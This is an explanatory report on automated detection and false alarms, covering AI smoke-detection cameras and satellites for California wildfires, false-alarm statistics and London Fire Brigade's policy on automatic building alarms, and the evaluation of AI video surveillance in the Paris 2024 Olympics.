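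Privacy protections may create another blind spot. Anyone can watch ALERTCalifornia's feeds online, and a camera that can zoom in on distant smoke could also follow a neighbour's car, so the University of California San Diego blurs homes, businesses, parking lots and other sensitive places. If the detector analyses the blurred images, it could miss the first smoke from a garden fire until it rises above the blurred area. The loss is probably small because residents are likely to notice the fire and report it, but it could be greater at an isolated house whose owners are away.

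### How many alerts are false?

The closest thing to a published false-alarm figure comes from the 2023 trial at six Cal Fire command centres. In nearly two months, the system alerted the agency to 128 incidents before any 911 call, and Cal Fire confirmed 77 of them as fires. The Los Angeles Times doesn't explain the other 51. Some may have been fog or dust, but others could have been planned burns or small fires that went out before anyone found them.

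The share of false alarms among all the system's alerts was probably below 40%. False alarms rarely coincide with a 911 call, so nearly all of them would be among the 128 alerts, while many correct alerts would be for fires someone had already reported. If the system detected 38% of its fires before a call, as in 2024, it found about 200 fires during the trial, and the 51 unconfirmed alerts made up about a fifth of all alerts.

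It is also unclear whether staff had dismissed some alerts on screen before anyone counted the 128. The count is about two a day across six command centres, which is very low for software that examines so many images. Falko Kuester, one of ALERTCalifornia's leaders, told KBIA that the whole network now records 10 million images a day, and Mori reports that the AI processes more than 7 million. Even one false alarm per 10,000 images would mean at least 700 a day, or more than 30 for each command centre. To limit false alarms to ten a day across California, the software could be wrong about only one image in several hundred thousand.

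Operators therefore have good reason to keep improving the detector. Kastner told KBIA that Pano's software once flagged a snow blower on a Colorado mountain as smoke. When a Cal Fire employee marks a detection as a fire or not, that answer becomes training data. This feedback can remove familiar mistakes, such as steam from a known geothermal field, but it helps less with a new camera in unfamiliar surroundings.

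Cameras also help staff reject false reports from people. Neal Driscoll, the director of ALERTCalifornia, told Scientific American that fire agencies used to have to send a battalion to find out whether a reported fire was real. In Santa Barbara County, someone called about what looked like a boat on fire off the coast. Fire department staff checked the cameras and saw only thick sea fog, which the AI had correctly ignored. A full account of false alarms would weigh these avoided trips against the time staff spend on bad alerts, but Cal Fire doesn't appear to have published either number.

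### Can a second program filter out the mistakes?

A second program could check the detector's alerts before a person sees them, such as a vision-language model, a general-purpose AI that can answer questions about pictures. *SmokeBench* (2025) tested such models on wildfire images and found that all of them failed to detect small or early smoke. The size of the smoke affected detection far more than its contrast with the background. The models did better with large plumes but could not mark their position precisely.

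The 2026 models that Zhao and colleagues tested still missed a lot of smoke. Their test had 112 images with smoke and 112 without, from 17 fires between January and September 2026. The smoke images were taken 5 to 40 minutes after the plume became visible, so the models had more smoke to detect than the first faint wisp. Even with an earlier image for comparison, the best model missed the smoke in 26% of the smoke images. With that earlier image, each model found smoke in 4 to 21 more images than it had without one, and none missed smoke it had previously found.

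False alarms were much less common. Two of the six models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3-VL, raised none, with or without the comparison image. For the other four, adding the comparison image raised the false-alarm rate from at most 2.4% to between 2.4% and 6%. But only 84 of the clear images were scored, because the other 28 served as comparison images. A model that raises no false alarms on 84 images could still have a true rate of around 3%. That would be far too high for a first detector that processes millions of images, but could be acceptable for a filter that checks only a few hundred alerts a day.

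Missed smoke is a greater concern. Suppose a camera detector catches 90 of 100 fires, and the best of these models, with a miss rate of 26%, then deletes every alert in which it sees no smoke. About 67 fires would remain. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because smoke that is clear enough for the detector is also easier for the model to detect. Still, it seems safer to use the model to rank alerts than to delete them, so that reviewers see the most likely fires first and still get to the others.

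Simpler filters check whether smoke persists from one frame to the next. In the video test by Dumitru and Spînu, such a filter reduced the number of harmless clips that triggered false alarms from 13 to one. Most of the reduction was in false flame detections, which fell from 69% to 6%. False smoke detections fell from 22% to zero, which implies that only nine clips tested for false smoke and that the filter removed just two false alarms. The clips came from a general collection of fire and smoke videos, not a working wildfire network, so a hillside camera could produce quite different results.

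Mistakes in the test images can distort these rates too. Sandireddy found that the dataset labelled a large white plume from a power station's cooling towers as smoke. A detector that correctly ignored the steam would be marked as having missed a fire. Tests on separate images also can't measure how long a detector takes to raise its first alert. That requires complete image sequences from real cameras, starting before the smoke appears, and a record of both the delay in minutes and the false alarms per camera per day.

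### Satellites

Satellites can watch land without cameras, but their orbits limit either how much detail they capture or how often they can check a place. Geostationary satellites stay above the same part of the Earth and send frequent updates, but they are too far away to detect very small fires. Satellites in low orbit capture more detail but pass over a place only a few times a day. Cal Fire also uses FireGuard, a service based on US Defense Department data. It updates as often as every ten minutes, but its resolution is about 400 metres. A square that wide covers about 40 acres, and Cal Fire wants to stop fires at about 10 acres, so the service is better suited to tracking a fire than to locating a small one.

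FireSat aims to combine fine detail with frequent passes by using many satellites. The nonprofit Earth Fire Alliance runs the project. Muon Space (2026), which builds the satellites, says they can detect fires as small as five by five metres. A prototype launched in March 2025 found a small roadside fire in Oregon that other satellites had missed. The first three operational satellites launched in July 2026. They were due to start supplying data around October, after three months of testing and calibration, according to myMotherLode's *California Launches First FireSat Wildfire Detection Satellites*.

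These three satellites will pass over every fire-prone region at least twice a day. With two evenly spaced passes, the average delay between a fire starting and the next pass is six hours, and the maximum is twelve. Muon Space expects hourly passes by 2029, which would cut the average delay to 30 minutes. The full constellation of more than 50 satellites, planned for 2030, would pass every 20 minutes, cutting the average delay to ten. Until then, FireSat will seldom detect a fire before a camera or a nearby resident does, but it could find fires in areas that have neither.

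Satellites produce false alarms too. In *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response* (Falconer, 2026), Jason Fallon of the US Wildland Fire Service says AI can help staff separate real fires from noise in satellite data. Muon Space cites projections that hourly satellite passes could save more than $1 billion a year in fire damage in the United States and protect 3,500 homes and other properties. The projections are for a satellite network that doesn't exist yet, and the savings will depend on how quickly crews can reach the fires it finds.

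### Do earlier alerts keep fires smaller?

Spotting a wildfire earlier probably makes it less likely to become large and costly, because crews can reach it while it is smaller. *Measuring the economic impact of early bushfire detection*, a study from the Australian National University, identifies the size of a fire when crews arrive as a key factor in that outcome.

The benefit depends on how fast the fire spreads. Suppose a camera detects a fire 5 minutes after it starts, while the first phone call would come after 25. Crews take 20 minutes to arrive in either case. If the fire spreads evenly in all directions, its area grows with the square of time.

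| Speed of the fire's edge | Size on arrival after the camera alert | Size on arrival after the phone call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre a minute | 0.5 acres | 1.6 acres |
| 3 metres a minute | 4.4 acres | 14 acres |
| 30 metres a minute | 440 acres | 1,400 acres |

Crews could probably put out the slow fire with or without the camera alert. The fastest fire is already very large when they arrive, even with the alert. The 20 minutes matter most for the fire in between, which is still under ten acres when crews arrive if the camera alerts them. Real fires spread unevenly, but early detection should still make the most difference to fires that are dangerous but controllable.

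Supporters of the cameras mostly point to individual successes. Mori reports that crews held Kern County's Trotter Fire to 52 acres in 2023, and that Driscoll estimates it might have reached nearly 4,000 without the AI imaging. Slumpff thought the Mount Laguna fire would otherwise probably have burnt hundreds of acres. Both may be right, but they work with the system, and neither estimate is based on a comparison with another fire. Infobae and Mori also mention the Kincade Fire of 2019, in which nobody died. California didn't add AI detection to its cameras until 2023, so it is evidence for cameras and evacuation planning, not for the AI.

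A list of small fires also can't show whether early alerts keep fires small, because most fires stay small anyway. Firehouse reports that 95% of Cal Fire's wildfires don't grow beyond ten acres. If the same were true of the 636 fires that the cameras caught early in 2024, about 604 would have stayed small even if the alerts had made no difference. The alerts could have kept only the other 32 from growing beyond ten acres. If they halved that number to 16, a researcher could probably detect the change in one year's data. A reduction of a tenth, or about three fires, would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between years.

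Comparing fires found by cameras with fires reported by phone would be misleading, because cameras tend to be first at night, when winds may be calmer, and in remote places, where crews have further to travel. A simple comparison of the years before and after 2023 would also be misleading, because fires could have become smaller as a result of extra crews and aircraft. According to myMotherLode, the state's yearly budget for fire protection has grown to $3.8 billion, almost double what it was a few years ago.

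A better study would compare areas that got cameras at different times. Suppose the share of fires that grow beyond ten acres falls from 6% to 4% after a district gets cameras, and from 6% to 5% over the same years in a similar district without them. Weather and extra firefighters would then probably account for one percentage point of the first district's drop, and the cameras could account for the other. Researchers could also compare a valley the camera can see with a neighbouring one hidden by a ridge. For each fire, they would need the times of the first alert, the first call and the crew's arrival, as well as the fire's size when the crew arrived.

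Cal Fire planned to add around 200 cameras in 2026. It could strengthen the evidence by choosing at random which of several equally suitable sites get them first, which would not require anyone to withhold an alert about a real fire. No such study appears to have been published, so the cameras' effect on fire size remains plausible but unmeasured.

A good study would need to measure more than the area burnt. Mark Kreider, a researcher working with the US Forest Service, told Boise State Public Radio that letting some remote fires burn can create burn scars that help to stop later fires. Early detection gives a fire manager more time to decide whether to do that. But if a study counted only acres, a fire that the manager chose to let burn would be recorded as a failure of the cameras.

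## What do decades of automatic fire alarms in buildings show?

Fire services publish how many false alarms they attend, but operators of wildfire cameras don't appear to publish similar figures. Automatic fire alarms have been common in buildings for decades, so the fire services' figures reflect everyday use, including alarms set off by burnt toast. In England, fire services attend more false alarms than fires. Most British fire services have responded by attending fewer automatic alarms, and the London Fire Brigade no longer attends most daytime automatic alarms in commercial buildings unless a person reports a fire.

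### How a detector decides

An optical smoke detector has a small dark chamber with a light source and a light sensor, placed so that the beam normally misses the sensor. Particles that drift into the chamber scatter light towards the sensor, and the detector raises an alert when enough light arrives. Steam, dust and hairspray also scatter light, so they can set it off. An ionisation detector passes a tiny electric current through the air in its chamber and raises an alert when smoke weakens the current.

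A heat detector raises an alert at a fixed temperature, often a little under 60°C, or when the temperature climbs unusually fast. Burnt toast rarely heats the ceiling enough to trigger one, so kitchens usually have heat detectors. The drawback is that the alert comes later, because a smouldering sofa can fill a room with smoke before the ceiling gets hot.

Multi-sensor detectors combine these measurements. A simple version needs thick smoke to trigger an alarm when the temperature is steady, but thinner smoke is enough when the temperature is rising. It gives fewer false alarms from toast than a plain smoke detector and still responds early to a flaming fire, but a smouldering fire that gives off little heat has to produce more smoke before the alarm sounds.

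Most false alarms have mundane causes. London Fire Brigade's *Managing and reducing false alarms* (2024) lists cooking fumes, shower steam, vaping, deodorant, insects, builders' dust, poor maintenance, and people who press the fire alarm button meaning to open a door. Engineers also cause false alarms by testing a system without telling the company that monitors it. The guidance attributes most false alarms to human error, and many of its remedies are cheap, such as moving the toaster or covering detectors during building work. In the United States, Ahrens and Evarts (2020) classed half of the false alarms in 2019 as unintentional, 31% as system malfunctions and 5% as malicious. Better electronics would therefore prevent only some false alarms.

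### What the official counts include

The table shows what England's fire services attended in the year to June 2026, using government data from Fire Risk Assessment Network's *Fire statistics*.

| Type of incident | Number | Share of all incidents |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm due to apparatus | 178,003 | 28% |
| False alarm with good intent | 77,028 | 12% |
| Malicious false alarm | 5,546 | 1% |
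| Fire | 158,659 | 25% |
| Other, such as road accidents and floods | 219,218 | 34% |

False alarms made up 41% of the total. The housing ministry's *Fire and rescue incident statistics, year ending September 2025* (MHCLG, 2026) defines a false alarm "due to apparatus" as one in which a fire alarm or firefighting equipment operates in error, including when someone sets it off by accident. A good-intent false alarm comes from a person who believed there was a fire.

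The same services attended 39,478 fires in homes and other buildings that year. If an automatic alarm had reported every one of them, 18% of the automatic alarms that crews attended would have been correct. This is a rough upper limit, and the true share must be lower because people phone in many fires.

The count covers only the alarms that crews attend, so it leaves out those that a caretaker silences or that a fire service declines to attend. A service can therefore halve its recorded false alarms by attending fewer alarms, even if the detectors go off as often as before.

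False alarms are at least as big a nuisance in the United States as in England, although they make up a much smaller share of fire department responses. The American share was 8.0% in 2024, the same as in 2020, according to the U.S. Fire Administration's *Statistics*. It is low mainly because 65% of American responses are medical calls and rescues. Without those, it rises to 23%. American departments also handled 2.2 false alarms for every fire, while England had 1.6, or 1.2 without the good-intent calls, which the American figures count separately. The mix of calls also affects the share in Guernsey, where false alarms account for more than half of call-outs, according to Guernsey Press' *Half of call-outs to the fire service are false alarms* (2026).

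Newer American figures are harder to use. A new national reporting system replaced the old one in 2026. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Fire Department Overall Run Profile as Reported to NERIS* (2026) covers 15.3 million responses from January to June, 4% of them to fires, but does not give a separate share for false alarms. Reporting is voluntary, and the system counts an incident twice if two departments respond to it, according to the methodology in the U.S. Fire Administration's *Fire Department Overall Run Profile* (2026).

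Detectors also miss fires. The English data for 2025/26 include 26,180 fires, apparently all in homes. Smoke alarms were present at 20,154 of them but did not operate in 4,924 of those, or about one in four. Some may have had flat batteries, and others may have been too far from a small fire for the smoke to reach them. False alarms can also lead to missed fires, such as when someone takes out the battery because burnt toast set off the alarm.

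### Waiting for a second detector

Some systems treat the first detector's alert as a warning to staff and sound the general alarm only when a second detector agrees. An office with 100 smoke detectors, each of which gives a false alarm once in 20 years on average, would have five false alarms a year. If these were unrelated, two would occur within ten minutes of each other about once in 2,000 years. But steam and dust can spread from one detector to another, and if they set off a second detector in one case out of five, the office would still have one false general alarm a year.

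London Fire Brigade's *Automatic fire alarms policy* says that several detectors going off together don't necessarily mean there is a fire. The brigade does respond if a switch shows that water is flowing through sprinkler pipes, which usually means that heat has already burst a sprinkler bulb.

The delay depends on where the second detector is. In an open-plan office, smoke may reach it within about a minute. A detector behind a closed fire door may not respond until the fire is dangerous, and one that is broken or covered may never respond. Pairing a smoke detector with a heat detector prevents most false alarms in which both are triggered by the same cause, since toast, for example, seldom triggers both. But the system then has to wait until there is enough heat to trigger the second detector.

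### Sending someone to look

The American fire alarm code, NFPA 72, allows a building to give its staff a few minutes to investigate an alert instead of waiting for a second detector. Staff have 15 seconds to acknowledge the first alert and then up to three minutes to find the cause and reset the system. The full alarm sounds if they don't acknowledge the alert, if time runs out or if a second detector goes off. Staff can therefore veto the alarm, but an unstaffed security desk delays it by only 15 seconds.

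Fire engineers often assume that a fire's heat output grows with the square of time, and on their standard "medium" curve it reaches about 1,000 kilowatts after five minutes. If a detector responds at two minutes, the fire is producing about 160 kilowatts, and by the end of a three-minute investigation it is producing about six times as much. A trained employee who arrives after 40 seconds with an extinguisher may do more good than an immediate evacuation, but one who can't read the alarm panel may spend all three minutes on the wrong floor.

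Delaying an evacuation puts people at risk, but delaying only the call to the fire service mostly puts the building at risk, provided that everyone leaves at once. London Fire Brigade suggests delaying the call where false alarms persist despite other measures. A timer can hold back the automatic signal during working hours, or the system can stop sending it while the building is occupied. The brigade advises using such measures only if the building's fire risk assessment supports them, and only with trained staff who can investigate safely. More than one person needs to know the system, to cover for holidays.

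### Questioning the caller

Many alarm systems send their signal to an alarm receiving centre, a private company whose staff phone the fire service. The brigade wants these centres to ring the building first and ask whether there is a fire. Its control room also questions the caller about each automatic alarm, a practice known as call challenge. The operator asks whether there is any sign of fire, whether anyone has investigated, and what the building is used for. If the caller doesn't know whether people live there, the operator treats the building as residential and sends a crew.

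These questions take less time than a search of the building, but the answers depend on what the caller knows. An employee in the car park can't see a fire in a third-floor store room, and the receiving centre's operator may be many miles away. Some receiving centres also get only a general fire signal, even when the panel in the building shows that a smoke detector and a heat detector have both gone off in the same room. Passing on these details would help the control room judge the call without any new detectors.

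### London stops attending

Automatic alarms accounted for 52,000 of London Fire Brigade's call-outs in 2023/24, almost 40% of the total. The brigade says less than 1% of the calls from commercial alarms turned out to be fires. News reports often describe all 52,000 call-outs as false, but the brigade's figure covers only commercial alarms.

Since 29 October 2024, the brigade has not attended automatic alarms in most commercial buildings between 7 a.m. and 8.30 p.m. unless a person reports a fire. In its guidance, it asks for signs of fire such as visible smoke, flames, heat or a smell of burning. From 8.30 p.m. to 7 a.m., it still attends automatic alarms everywhere.

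The exemptions mostly protect people who are asleep or can't easily leave. Crews still respond to automatic alarms at homes, hotels and prisons and, according to BBC News' *London firefighters to halt automatic alarm callouts*, at hospitals, nurseries and care homes. Listed heritage buildings and sites with large volumes of dangerous substances are also exempt. Health centres, data centres and railway stations, including underground stations, are not exempt, because the brigade expects staff or passengers to call. Storing lithium batteries doesn't by itself exempt a building. The brigade widened the list after a public consultation, and it can add individual buildings of "substantial public significance", though it doesn't invite applications.

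In 2025, the first full calendar year of the policy, London Fire Brigade attended 47,500 automatic alarms, which made up 34% of its incidents. That was 4,500 fewer alarms than in 2023/24, a drop of 9%, or about 12 fewer a day. The alarms' share of incidents fell from almost 40%, but this exaggerates the policy's effect because the brigade also attended more incidents of other kinds. If its total had stayed at about 130,000, the share would have been 37%. The 9% drop is also only an estimate of the effect, because the number of alarms in London could have risen or fallen without the policy.

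London's policy exempts alarms in purpose-built flats and all alarms at night, so a modest result is to be expected. Across England, purpose-built flats produced more than 56,000 false alarms in the year to March 2026, or 22% of the total, according to News on the Block's *Over 56,000 emergency callouts for false alarms in purpose-built flats*.

### Does a real fire now wait for a phone call?

By the brigade's own figures, for every 100 commercial alarms it skips, it avoids at least 99 needless trips and leaves at most one fire waiting for a caller. The policy is worthwhile if the delay in reaching that one fire does less harm than the 99 trips would. Each trip takes a crew away from training and possibly from a real emergency, and fire engines driving at speed can injure people. Some of the fires would also have been minor, or someone would have phoned about them anyway.

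In an occupied office, the wait for a 999 call is probably short. Someone smells smoke, the building empties and an employee dials 999. The wait could be longer if everyone assumes that the alarm has already alerted the fire service, as it once would have. In Fire Safety Matters' *AXA UK advises firms to check risk assessments*, an executive at the insurer AXA said that employees need to know to dial 999 themselves during the working day. The company also urged London businesses to review staff training.

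Empty buildings are a more serious problem. The policy depends on the time of day, whether or not anyone is in the building, so an office that closes at weekends has nobody to confirm a fire on a Sunday afternoon. The brigade says the people responsible for such a building should arrange for the alarm receiving centre to filter its signals, but a centre that phones an empty office gets no answer. A passer-by may not notice anything until smoke comes out of a window. After the consultation, the brigade exempted schools, so crews go to an empty school without confirmation. Empty warehouses present the same problem but have no general exemption.

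The brigade says the Fire and Rescue Services Act 2004 doesn't oblige it to attend an automatic alarm when nobody suspects or has confirmed a fire. It also argues that every commercial building should already have a plan for getting people out without firefighters' help. That argument works for an office full of alert adults, but an evacuation plan doesn't protect the building or its contents. The number of alarms attended doesn't show whether the policy makes fires worse. To assess that, the brigade would need to publish, for each daytime fire in a building under the policy, when the alarm went off, when someone called and how far the fire had spread when crews arrived.

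### What AI could add

AI in a building's fire alarm system can check video for smoke and flames or learn to interpret the readings of ordinary sensors.

A camera can see smoke near the floor of a warehouse before it reaches a detector on a high ceiling. It can't see inside a cupboard or a ceiling void, and steam, reflections, welding and orange clothing may look like smoke or fire. Sandireddy (2026) tested two compact detectors on individual images, not in a working building. The better one wrongly flagged 0.8% of clear images while missing about 10% of fire and smoke images. At that false-alarm rate, a camera checking one image a second would produce nearly 700 false detections a day. Most indoor scenes are easier than the test images, and requiring smoke to persist for several seconds would remove many mistakes, but steam from a kettle can last longer than that and still cause a false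 detection.

The other approach uses the pattern of several readings over time. Steam raises humidity and scatters light but produces no carbon monoxide. A smouldering fire often produces carbon monoxide early, with little heat, while a flaming one raises the temperature quickly. Older multi-sensor detectors follow a fixed rule, but engineers can train a classifier to learn these combinations from recordings of fires and harmless events. The classifier may misclassify events that are missing from the recordings, such as someone vaping in the toilets if the recordings include cigarettes but no vapes.

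A convincing test would put the detectors in working kitchens, bathrooms and workshops as well as a laboratory. A manufacturer could show that its detector gives fewer than one false alarm in 20 years by installing 60 of them for a year and recording no false alarms. At a true rate of one in 20 years, they would produce three on average, and the chance of seeing none would be only 5%. The test would also need real fires, because otherwise a detector that never raised an alert would pass. If the detectors caught all of about 60 test fires, the manufacturer could conclude with similar confidence that they miss fewer than 5%.

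Product standards already test for both false alarms and missed fires to some extent. UL 268, the American standard for smoke detectors in alarm systems, includes a test in which hamburgers cook under a grill and the detector must stay silent until the smoke reaches a set density. It also requires the detector to respond to burning and smouldering polyurethane foam, so a manufacturer can't meet the standard just by making the detector less sensitive. FM Approvals, an American certification body, has a separate standard for video fire detectors. A certificate applies to the product that the laboratory tested, which matters more for learned software than for a bimetal strip. Retraining a classifier to ignore steam could make it miss some smoke, so the laboratory should repeat the fire tests after a significant update.

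Video may be most useful for confirming an alarm from an ordinary detector. If a smoke detector goes off in an empty warehouse, someone at the receiving centre could check the nearest camera. London's guidance doesn't explicitly cover this case, but a person who sees smoke on a screen and dials 999 would seem to be reporting an actual sign of fire. That would close part of the Sunday-afternoon gap. An AI alert sent straight to the brigade would presumably count as another automatic alarm.

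### How fire services came to discount alarms

London adopted its policy after almost all other British fire services had introduced measures to attend fewer false alarms, according to London Fire Brigade. The fire chiefs' council and the national inspectorate supported these measures. The brigade warns businesses that people who hear too many false alarms may start to ignore them. Fire services have reacted in a similar way, but they have done so openly and under written rules. Much of the work of checking alarms has moved from firefighters to receptionists, caretakers and security guards.

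Not every authority sees a need to react. In Illinois, false alarms rose by 13.5% between 2021 and 2024, to 146,649. In the Daily Herald's *Fire departments are handling more false alarms*, a state official said he looks first at the percentages, which had barely changed because other calls had risen too. Similarly, England's false alarms rose by 19% in the ten years to September 2025, while their share of incidents fell from 42% to 39%. A percentage is a poor guide here, because a crew at a false alarm is just as unavailable however many other incidents there are.

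London's rule also takes little account of how good a particular alarm is. When asked whether multi-sensor detectors would qualify for an automatic response, the brigade said that a fire in a commercial building must still be confirmed, and that a caller should mention it if several sensors have gone off. A company that replaces its old smoke detectors may spare its staff many false alarms, but during the day the brigade will treat its new alarm the same as one that often goes off when there is no fire.

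## How did AI video surveillance perform at the Paris Olympics?

In the Paris metro during the 2024 Olympics, about three in four AI alerts for intruders, unattended objects and dense crowds were correct, but fewer than one in 100 gave staff a reason to act. These figures come from the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), an independent evaluation of the software for the French Parliament. Fire services record whether an automatic alarm turned out to be a fire, but the French operators also recorded whether a correct alert was useful, and the software did much worse on that measure.

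### What the 2023 law allowed

SNCF, the national railway company, has about 70,000 cameras in its stations and trains and only a few dozen people to watch them. The government wanted software to pick out the scenes worth checking. After security problems at the Champions League football final in May 2022, two Senate committees recommended a law to permit such software, and the approaching Games made the law more urgent.

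Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 allowed software to analyse live video at sports, recreational and cultural events that were particularly exposed to terrorism or serious danger to people. It also covered the surrounding area and the public transport serving these events. A decree listed eight things the software could look for: an unattended object, a weapon, a person or vehicle going the wrong way, an intrusion into a closed or sensitive area, a person on the ground after a fall, a crowd movement, an excessively dense crowd, and the start of a fire.

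The law banned face recognition and any link to other databases of personal information. An alert could only report one of the eight events and could not by itself justify a decision about anyone. An operator therefore had to judge each alert before sending help, which is human approval. The prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use, for a month at most. The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, upheld the article with reservations in *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023). One reservation requires the prefect to end an authorisation as soon as the reasons for it disappear.

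### Who tested the software

Between April and December 2024, the Paris police, SNCF, the metro operator RATP and the town of Cannes used the software at 33 events, in about 70 places and with about 800 cameras. The camera total is the sum of each organisation's largest single deployment. RATP alone rotated the software among 830 cameras during the Olympics, running it on no more than 300 at once.

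The state had divided the contract by region, hoping to try several products. But outside the Paris region only Cannes took part, so Wintics supplied the police, SNCF and RATP, while Videtics supplied Cannes. A third company won part of the contract, but its software never ran. The results therefore mostly reflect Wintics's product as it was in 2024.

The committee included two deputies, two senators, specialists in data protection and technology, and representatives of the police, SNCF and RATP. Its members visited control rooms and talked to operators, but the organisations using the software supplied the counts, and each had devised its own indicators. A difference between RATP's and SNCF's counts may therefore partly reflect what each counted as useful.

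### Setting up each camera

Before an event, technicians had to calibrate the software for each camera. They drew a zone on the picture, chose what the software should detect inside it, and set thresholds, such as how many people per square metre should trigger an alert. Small mistakes can produce a lot of false alerts. For example, if the zone around a service door extends slightly into the corridor, the software flags every passenger who walks past as an intruder.

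The camera also has to stay still. When it turns, the zone either drops out of view or moves with the camera and covers something else. Cannes has 997 cameras, but most of them move, and the town used only 17.

SNCF initially spent nearly two weeks calibrating the software for events that lasted one to three days. RATP took ten days before the Olympics and none before the Paralympics, presumably because it could reuse its settings. Cannes had four days before its film festival, because a representative of the interior ministry had to be present. The law made calibration harder because it tied the software to particular events, leaving operators little opportunity to adjust it beforehand.

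Unlike Cal Fire's smoke detector, the software did not learn from operators' corrections once it was in use. The trial's rules did not allow this, so an operator who saw the same false alarm every evening could only redraw the zone, change the threshold or put up with it.

### Correct alerts that nobody needed

The committee distinguishes technical from operational false alarms. A technical false alarm is a mistake by the software, such as reporting an abandoned bag where there is only a shadow. An operational false alarm is a correct alert that needs no action, for instance because the intruder is a maintenance worker. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing venue east of Paris, the software correctly flagged two police patrols that had walked into a closed area.

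The term "operational false alarm" is a little misleading, because the event did happen. The table counts such alerts as correct and shows separately how many were operationally relevant. The RATP figures are for the Olympics.

| Operator and event | Alerts | Correct | False | Operationally relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, intrusion | 1,546 | 1,222 (79%) | 324 (21%) | 11 (0.7%) |
| RATP, unattended objects | 193 | 42 (22%) | 151 (78%) | 2 (1.0%) |
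| RATP, crowd density | 346 | 305 (88%) | 41 (12%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| SNCF, unattended objects | 270 | 102 (38%) | 168 (62%) | 21 (7.8%) |

Crowd density alerts were the most often correct but the least often relevant. Metro platforms fill up whenever a train is late or a match ends, and staff rarely need software to notice. The committee also found the technical performance generally satisfactory but the operational value limited.

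Better software would do little for RATP's intrusion alerts. Eliminating all 324 false alarms would raise the share of relevant alerts only from 0.7% to 0.9%. To raise it further, RATP would have to give the software data on who is allowed where, or monitor only places where nobody should ever be. Better software would help more with SNCF's unattended-object alerts, where eliminating the 168 false alarms would raise the relevant share from 8% to 21%.

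RATP could cope with the volume of alerts. It ran the software for 20 days during the Olympics. These three categories produced about 104 alerts a day, which would take three and a half hours to check at two minutes each. Its operators sat in a dedicated room, looked at neighbouring cameras when in doubt, and passed only the plausible alerts to the security control centre, which decided whether to send anyone. The 14 relevant alerts averaged about two every three days.

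### An alarm every 30 seconds

At the Cannes film festival, from 14 to 26 May 2024, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alarms, or about one every 30 seconds, day and night. The town had assigned one municipal police officer per shift to deal with them.

The officers handled 25,639 alarms (69%), an average of one every 44 seconds without a break, and left the other 11,555 unhandled. None of the alarms required an officer on the ground.

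Cannes had nearly 500 times as many alarms per camera per day as RATP had in the three categories above. The comparison shows that a system of 17 cameras can overwhelm its operator while one of 300 doesn't, but it can't show which product was better, because the two used different software in very different places. The officers at Cannes were formally allowed to reject any alarm, but nobody can examine a street scene properly at that pace for eight hours. A log that records an alarm as handled doesn't show whether the officer studied the picture or just cleared it.

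The zero is hard to interpret. Perhaps nothing serious happened in front of those 17 cameras, or officers already in the street dealt with anything that did. Something serious could also have been among the 11,555 alarms that nobody handled.

### Why fire detection did so badly

The committee rated fire detection "très insatisfaisant" (very unsatisfactory), a rating it gave to only one other function, the detection of people who had fallen. The software mistook headlights, flashing lights, signs and reflections for flames. All of these are common outside a stadium at night, and emergency vehicles' flashing lights are most likely to appear when the control room is already busy.

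Fire detection was not a priority in the purchase. Bidders' products had to detect intrusions, crowd movements and excessive density, but detecting fires, weapons, unattended objects and fallen people was optional. The share of optional events that a product detected counted for 10% of its score, compared with 40% for price. SNCF and RATP then chose not to use fire detection, so there was little experience to judge it by.

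The Paris police nevertheless counted only three false alarms among seven fire detections. That share, 43%, is lower than either transport operator's share for unattended objects. But one more false alarm would have raised it to 50%, and with so few detections the 95% confidence interval runs from 10% to 82%, so the detector could be good or very poor.

The police had few chances to collect more. At most of the Olympic sites, they connected fewer than ten cameras and looked for one to three kinds of event. The software ran from three hours before the competition until two hours after it.

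Operational totals can also overstate how well the software worked, because they leave out whatever the operators abandoned. The police tried to detect fallen people during the set-up phase, but the software confused them with any object of similar size. The police dropped the function before the operational phase, so its many false alarms don't appear in the operational results. If they also kept fire detection off the cameras that caused the most trouble, the seven detections would be an unusually favourable sample.

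Even if four of the seven alerts were genuine fires, we wouldn't know how many fires the software missed. It would have caught 80% if five fires had started in view of the cameras, but only 10% if 40 had. Spectators and stewards would probably have noticed most fires anyway, which limits what even a good fire detector could add at a crowded event.

### Almost nobody counted the misses

To find events the software missed, someone has to watch the same video and compare the results. The operators rarely did this, citing a lack of time and staff. The committee accepts this explanation for crowd movements but finds it less convincing for other events.

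SNCF reviewed the incidents reported to its control centre and found none that the software should have detected on the cameras and dates concerned. It also examined the crowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024 and found that none of the cameras set to detect dense crowds had been in a position to see it. The software had made no technical error, but a passenger in the crush would reasonably say that the system had missed it.

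The Paris police did not check for missed detections on their own initiative. When the software flagged two patrols in a closed area at Vaires-sur-Marne, the committee asked whether any others had entered it that day. The police found only those two. Two cases are very little evidence, but the check was easy and no one had thought to do it before the committee asked.

The committee had wanted staff to stage events by leaving a bag, walking into a closed area or simulating a fire. Even small tests like these can be informative. If staff left 20 bags and the software flagged them all, an operator could be 95% confident that it missed fewer than about 14% of bags left in similar conditions. If it missed one, technicians could look at the recording and move the camera or the zone.

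### Should the screen show what triggered the alert?

The French alerts gave the camera, the time and the kind of event, but did not mark the relevant part of the picture. An operator at SNCF got the French words for "unattended object" and a view of a station concourse full of luggage, without the red box that a Californian dispatcher sees.

The operators disagreed about whether this was a good thing. A box would make many false alarms obvious, since an operator who sees one around a headlight knows at once that there is no fire. It would also help technicians work out which zones need redrawing. Without a box, an operator who finds nothing wrong can't tell whether the software made a mistake or they overlooked a bag behind a pillar.

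But a box steers the operator's judgement. The CNCDH, France's human rights advisory commission, warned in 2024 that automation bias would leave the agent carrying out the machine's suggestions instead of controlling it. Operators who have to find the reason for an alert themselves must at least look at the scene. A box around an intruder also raises a legal difficulty, because the law limits an alert to naming the event and the box singles out a person, even though it doesn't identify them.

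The time available to the operator seems to matter most. With 100 alerts a day, the operator has time to search the picture and may well judge it more independently without the box. But when an alert arrives every 30 seconds, the operator can't search properly, so leaving out the box mainly makes the check worse. A designer could also show the plain picture first and reveal the box when the operator asks for it. Testing the versions on staged events would show which leads to fewer mistakes, but the trial didn't include such a comparison.

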